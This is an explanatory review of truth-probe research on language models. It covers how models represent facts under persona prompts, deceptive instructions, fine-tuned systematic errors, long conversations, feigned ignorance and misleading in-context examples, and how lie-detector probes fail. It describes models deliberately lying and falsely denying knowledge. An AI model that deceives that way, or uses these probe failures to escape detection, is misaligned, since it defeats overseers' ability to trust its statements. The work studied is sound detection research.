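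If a probe trained in the original context scores low in the new one, the information may still be there, encoded along a different direction. Researchers can check this by training a second probe in the new context.

A high probe score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, later layers may not use it, and the probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives an example of information that seems to go unused. In a task with competing variables, a probe on the final layer identified the correct value in 73.9 per cent of the cases where the model had chosen a wrong one, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

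In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a truth probe reads with what affects a model's output. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements deceptively and split its activations into sparse autoencoder features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the choice between "True" and "False" was to each one. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would predict 0.6. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe read flipped about 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. In one test, nearly all the flips went from "True" to "False", so the removal changed the output without making the model honest.

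### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to err under known conditions. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 models. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. On questions about capitals, Bob accepts the city with the most people in its region.

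Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues set out three hypotheses. If knowledge is context-dependent, the model represents Alice's answer only when Alice is in the prompt, perhaps along a single direction that means "the character here would call this true". If knowledge is context-independent, both characters' answers can be read from the model whichever name is in the prompt. Under their chameleon hypothesis, the model represents the truth (or the view of some typical character) in every context and adjusts its output to fit the character.

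They trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. To express the result, they used the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor, an average AUROC of 0.53, comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The ceiling, an average of 0.89, comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, which reads the activations after appending each possible answer to the prompt, recovered 89 per cent of the gap, for an AUROC of about 0.85. It still recovered 75 per cent when the researchers trained the probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. An ordinary probe at the last prompt token recovered 81 and 68 per cent in the same two tests.

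Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't switch to the model's output when the name changed to Alice. Together, the two results suggest that the model's knowledge is independent of context. In later layers, however, Alice's probes sometimes followed Bob's false answers. Those layers still contained the truth, but sometimes in a form that the original probe misclassified. A new probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts reached 0.862 on the hard questions in the final layer, almost the same as in Alice's prompts (0.867).

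Some results are weaker than the averages suggest. On science questions, the best method recovered only 40 per cent of the gap in the hard test. For capitals, the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so there was almost no gap to recover. Some prompts are also worded "Does Bob think that...", in which case Bob's mistaken view is arguably the right answer.

More importantly, fine-tuning had trained these models to give either set of answers depending on a name. A persona prompt involves no such training, so an ordinary model may be less likely to keep the two sets separate.

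Mallen and colleagues also tested whether the probe directions affect the output. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average vector and $\mathbf{w}$ has length one, they reversed each vector's position along the probe direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 2\,\big((\mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}) \cdot \mathbf{w}\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Directions computed as the average for true items minus the average for false ones changed the answers much more than directions from logistic regression did. The effect was still fairly small in the middle layers, where probes transferred best. Probes could therefore easily read the truth under Bob, but there is much less evidence that the model used it.

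### Facts that change sides during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a less stable picture without any fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and yes-or-no questions. They gave the model each question with "Yes" and with "No" as the answer, recorded the residual stream at the answer token, and trained a probe to recognise the factual answer. If $\phi$ is the probe's score before the conversion to a probability, the margin over a set of questions is

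$$\sum_i \phi(q_i, \text{factual answer}) - \phi(q_i, \text{other answer})$$

A negative margin means that the false answers now look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

In a first test, the prompt began with a user announcing that it was opposite day, followed by two sample questions with reversed answers. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin became negative. The probe may have learned only to recognise the expected answer, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, labelled by what is actually true, and used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

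They then replayed two existing conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
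| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's readings followed the same pattern. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margins for consciousness and chakras became negative. The correct answer to a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) is debatable, but the correct answers to the chakra questions are less so.

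The change seems to depend on the role the model plays. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the readings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. They hardly changed when the model wrote a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. After one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier claims about chakras, the readings moved part of the way back. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma behaved much like the 27-billion one, but the 4-billion one showed little change.

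The model computes these vectors while it processes a "Yes" or "No" that is already in its input, so they can't have caused that answer. In a separate test, Lampinen and colleagues changed activations before the answer, along a direction that predicts "Yes". With no conversation, this made Gemma say "Yes" more often. After the chakra conversation, the same change pushed it towards "No", but the effect did not reverse after the conversation about consciousness.

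### Do the two results conflict?

The results mostly agree on general facts. Probes can read the truth from a model that is making Bob's mistakes, and they can still read basic science from a model that has just generated text calling itself a god. The results differ on the questions that the context changes. Bob's mistakes were on exactly the questions tested, and the probes still tracked the truth, but the readings for questions about chakras reversed.

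The quirky models' training may explain part of this, since it taught them two sets of answers. The probes differed too. Mallen and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same kind of question, while Lampinen and colleagues trained theirs on general facts and applied it to unusual topics. Gemma's answers about chakras were also less certain to begin with.

The vectors can also still distinguish true answers from false ones when the probe's reading is reversed. If every false answer scores above every true one, the AUROC is 0, but changing the probe's sign separates them perfectly. This doesn't prove that the model has kept its original knowledge, because vectors that only record whether an answer fits the conversation would separate them equally well. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need some true statements that fit the conversation or some false ones that don't.

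### Truth probes under role-play

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used such statements. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the ether transmits light, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Both kinds are false, so any difference in the probe's reading comes from something other than truth.

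With a persona prompt, Llama identified itself as the character every time. For all 15 characters, the probe's scores for falsehoods the character believes rose relative to its scores for falsehoods the character rejects. But the two sets of scores stayed close together, and the believed falsehoods did not reach the range of true statements. Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character moved their scores by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. When a user challenged one of these claims, the fine-tuned model stood by it only 14 per cent of the time.

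Sturgeon and colleagues placed the statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. They report similar results with the statements in the model's own turn. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used answers that models wrote themselves. The researchers collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, which answered both as a helpful assistant and as 15 characters who deny basic facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

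Most of the eight earlier probes they tested scored well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama. But every true answer came with the assistant prompt and every false one with a persona prompt, so a probe could score well just by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt. One probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, so both now ranked falsehoods above truths more often than not. Further tests suggested that the probes had learned to detect compliance with instructions. When a correct answer broke a formatting instruction and a wrong answer obeyed it, seven of the eight probes scored the wrong answer higher.

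Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, including questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 in Llama under the shared persona prompt and never scored below 0.900 in any of the three models. So the earlier probes failed largely because of their training data, and a better probe could still detect the truth.

This makes Lampinen and colleagues' result more puzzling. They also used Gemma 3 27B and trained their probe on cases where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, yet the probe reversed on the topic of the conversation. The results may differ because a one-line persona changes less than a long conversation, or because of the training questions or the token where they read the vector. Applying both probes to the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

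The new probe reads the vector after a complete answer, so even a perfect score would leave the question about recall open. The probe can show that the model represents "the Moon landing was real" as true when that sentence is in its input, but not that the model had recalled this before answering as a conspiracy theorist.

Reading the vector before the answer helps only if the probe can distinguish the true answer from the one the model will output. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, read this vector while a model labelled statements "True" or "False". When they told Llama-3.1-8B to be deceptive, its accuracy on simple statements fell from 97 to 10 per cent. A probe could predict the label the instruction called for whether the model was told to be truthful, deceptive or neither. The researchers suggest that the model keeps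 the fact and that later layers swap the label.

However, they trained a separate probe for each instruction. The deceptive instruction always requires the opposite of the true label, so a probe that predicts either label can predict the other if its sign is reversed. Its success therefore doesn't show which of the two the model represents. The activations also differed most in the early and middle layers, earlier than we might expect if only the final choice of label had changed. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't prove the causal account.

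### Real and feigned ignorance

A persona can also make a model claim not to know something. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared false and honest denials with identical wording. In their data, Llama-3.3-70B replied "I do not know the answer" 78 times when it had shown elsewhere that it did know, and 112 times when it did not.

They first tried directions computed from honest and deceptive personas. These directions responded mainly to the words of a denial, and in most of the models did no better on identical denials than random directions could. They then built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question, then subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the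 answerable ones.

This direction separated false denials from honest ones in two of four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. The wording of the reply can't explain this, but the questions might, because the false and honest denials answered different questions. A text classifier that saw no activations could tell the two groups of 60 questions apart 95 per cent of the time. With better-matched pairs of questions, that figure fell to 86 per cent, and a direction built from those pairs still met all 11 criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

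This method could help show whether an open model that refuses to answer a question in the role of an artist still contains the answer. But it detects only whether the model treats the question as one it can answer, which the model might do without having retrieved the answer.

### When the prompt supplies a competing answer

A prompt can also contradict a fact the model learned in training. After "Ireland's capital is Cork. The capital of Ireland is", some attention heads could copy "Cork" from the prompt while other components recall "Dublin". Both can add to the residual stream in the same run, and the model outputs the answer with more support. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that copying and recall used different components in small transformers trained to do one or the other depending on a cue.

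In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder conflict, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a false rule. In one case, a user claims that the net force on an object is its mass times its final speed, divided by the time taken, and three examples apply this formula. The model must then find the actual net force on a real 4 kg object that accelerates from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The right answer is 8 newtons, and the false rule gives 24.

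The full test has 3,500 such questions from 700 families, each built around one false rule. Among answers that matched either the real or the false rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the real rule 55 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 14 per cent. In the Qwen3 base models, removing the examples raised the share following the real rule by 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the user's claim raised it by 7.5.

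Li and colleagues then looked for neurons responsible for the effect in Qwen3-4B Base. They compared each full prompt with the same prompt without its examples, and recorded activations just before the token at which the two possible answers diverge. They could do this for 695 families. They used 486 to choose neurons and kept 209 for testing.

Let $\Delta a_k$ be the rise in neuron $k$'s activation when the examples are present. For each neuron in the last 12 of the 36 layers, they computed

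$$S_k = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta a_k}{\text{standard deviation of } \Delta a_k}, \qquad O_k = \text{mean of } \Delta a_k \, \mathbf{v}_k \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{real}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{false}})$$

A positive $S_k$ means that the examples tend to raise the activation, and a negative $O_k$ means that the change directly favours the false answer. They kept only neurons that met both conditions and whose activation moved in the same direction in at least 60 per cent of the families. They ranked these neurons by the product of $S_k$, the size of $O_k$ and each neuron's percentage.

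In the 209 test families, they ran the full prompt but replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from the prompt without examples. For comparison, they did the same with five random sets of neurons from the same layers, each roughly the size of $S_k$.

| Neurons replaced | Average change in the real answer's lead | Range for the random sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.024 | −0.005 to +0.006 |
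| 20 | +0.047 | +0.001 to +0.012 |
| 50 | +0.069 | −0.020 to +0.011 |

The answers moved in the expected direction, and they moved further than with any of the random sets. The team also tested every held-out family, not just those where the examples had changed the answer. This avoids the selection problem in the patching study of good and bad students.

But the effect is tiny. A shift of 0.069 would raise the real answer's probability from 25 per cent to about 26 per cent if the false answer had the other 75. For 20 neurons, the standard error was 0.035 and the average was only 1.3 standard errors above zero, so it could be due to chance. The random sets also didn't match the chosen neurons in how strongly they push towards the false answer. Late neurons selected for pushing towards that answer should push less when researchers undo the change.

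The selection score can be far from the actual effect. By the formula for $O_k$, the top-ranked neuron's change in activation alone should have favoured the false answer by 1.03 on average in the first group of families. Yet replacing the top five neurons together shifted the lead by only 0.024 in the second group. The formula leaves out the final normalisation, which may explain much of the gap, and the last layer may also have offset part of the change.

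Li and colleagues cautiously conclude that the results fit a partly concentrated pathway in the late layers but don't show that these neurons are specific to learning from examples. They also note that removing the examples changes the prompt's length and format. A prompt with examples that follow the correct rule would be a closer comparison.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the real answer was still inside the model. The researchers measured the real answer's lead over the false one, and that lead rises whether the real answer gains support or the false one loses it. The model may also never have worked out the real answer. To reach 8 newtons, it has to recall the correct formula and then calculate. With three examples of another formula in the prompt, it may have done only the calculation that gives 24.
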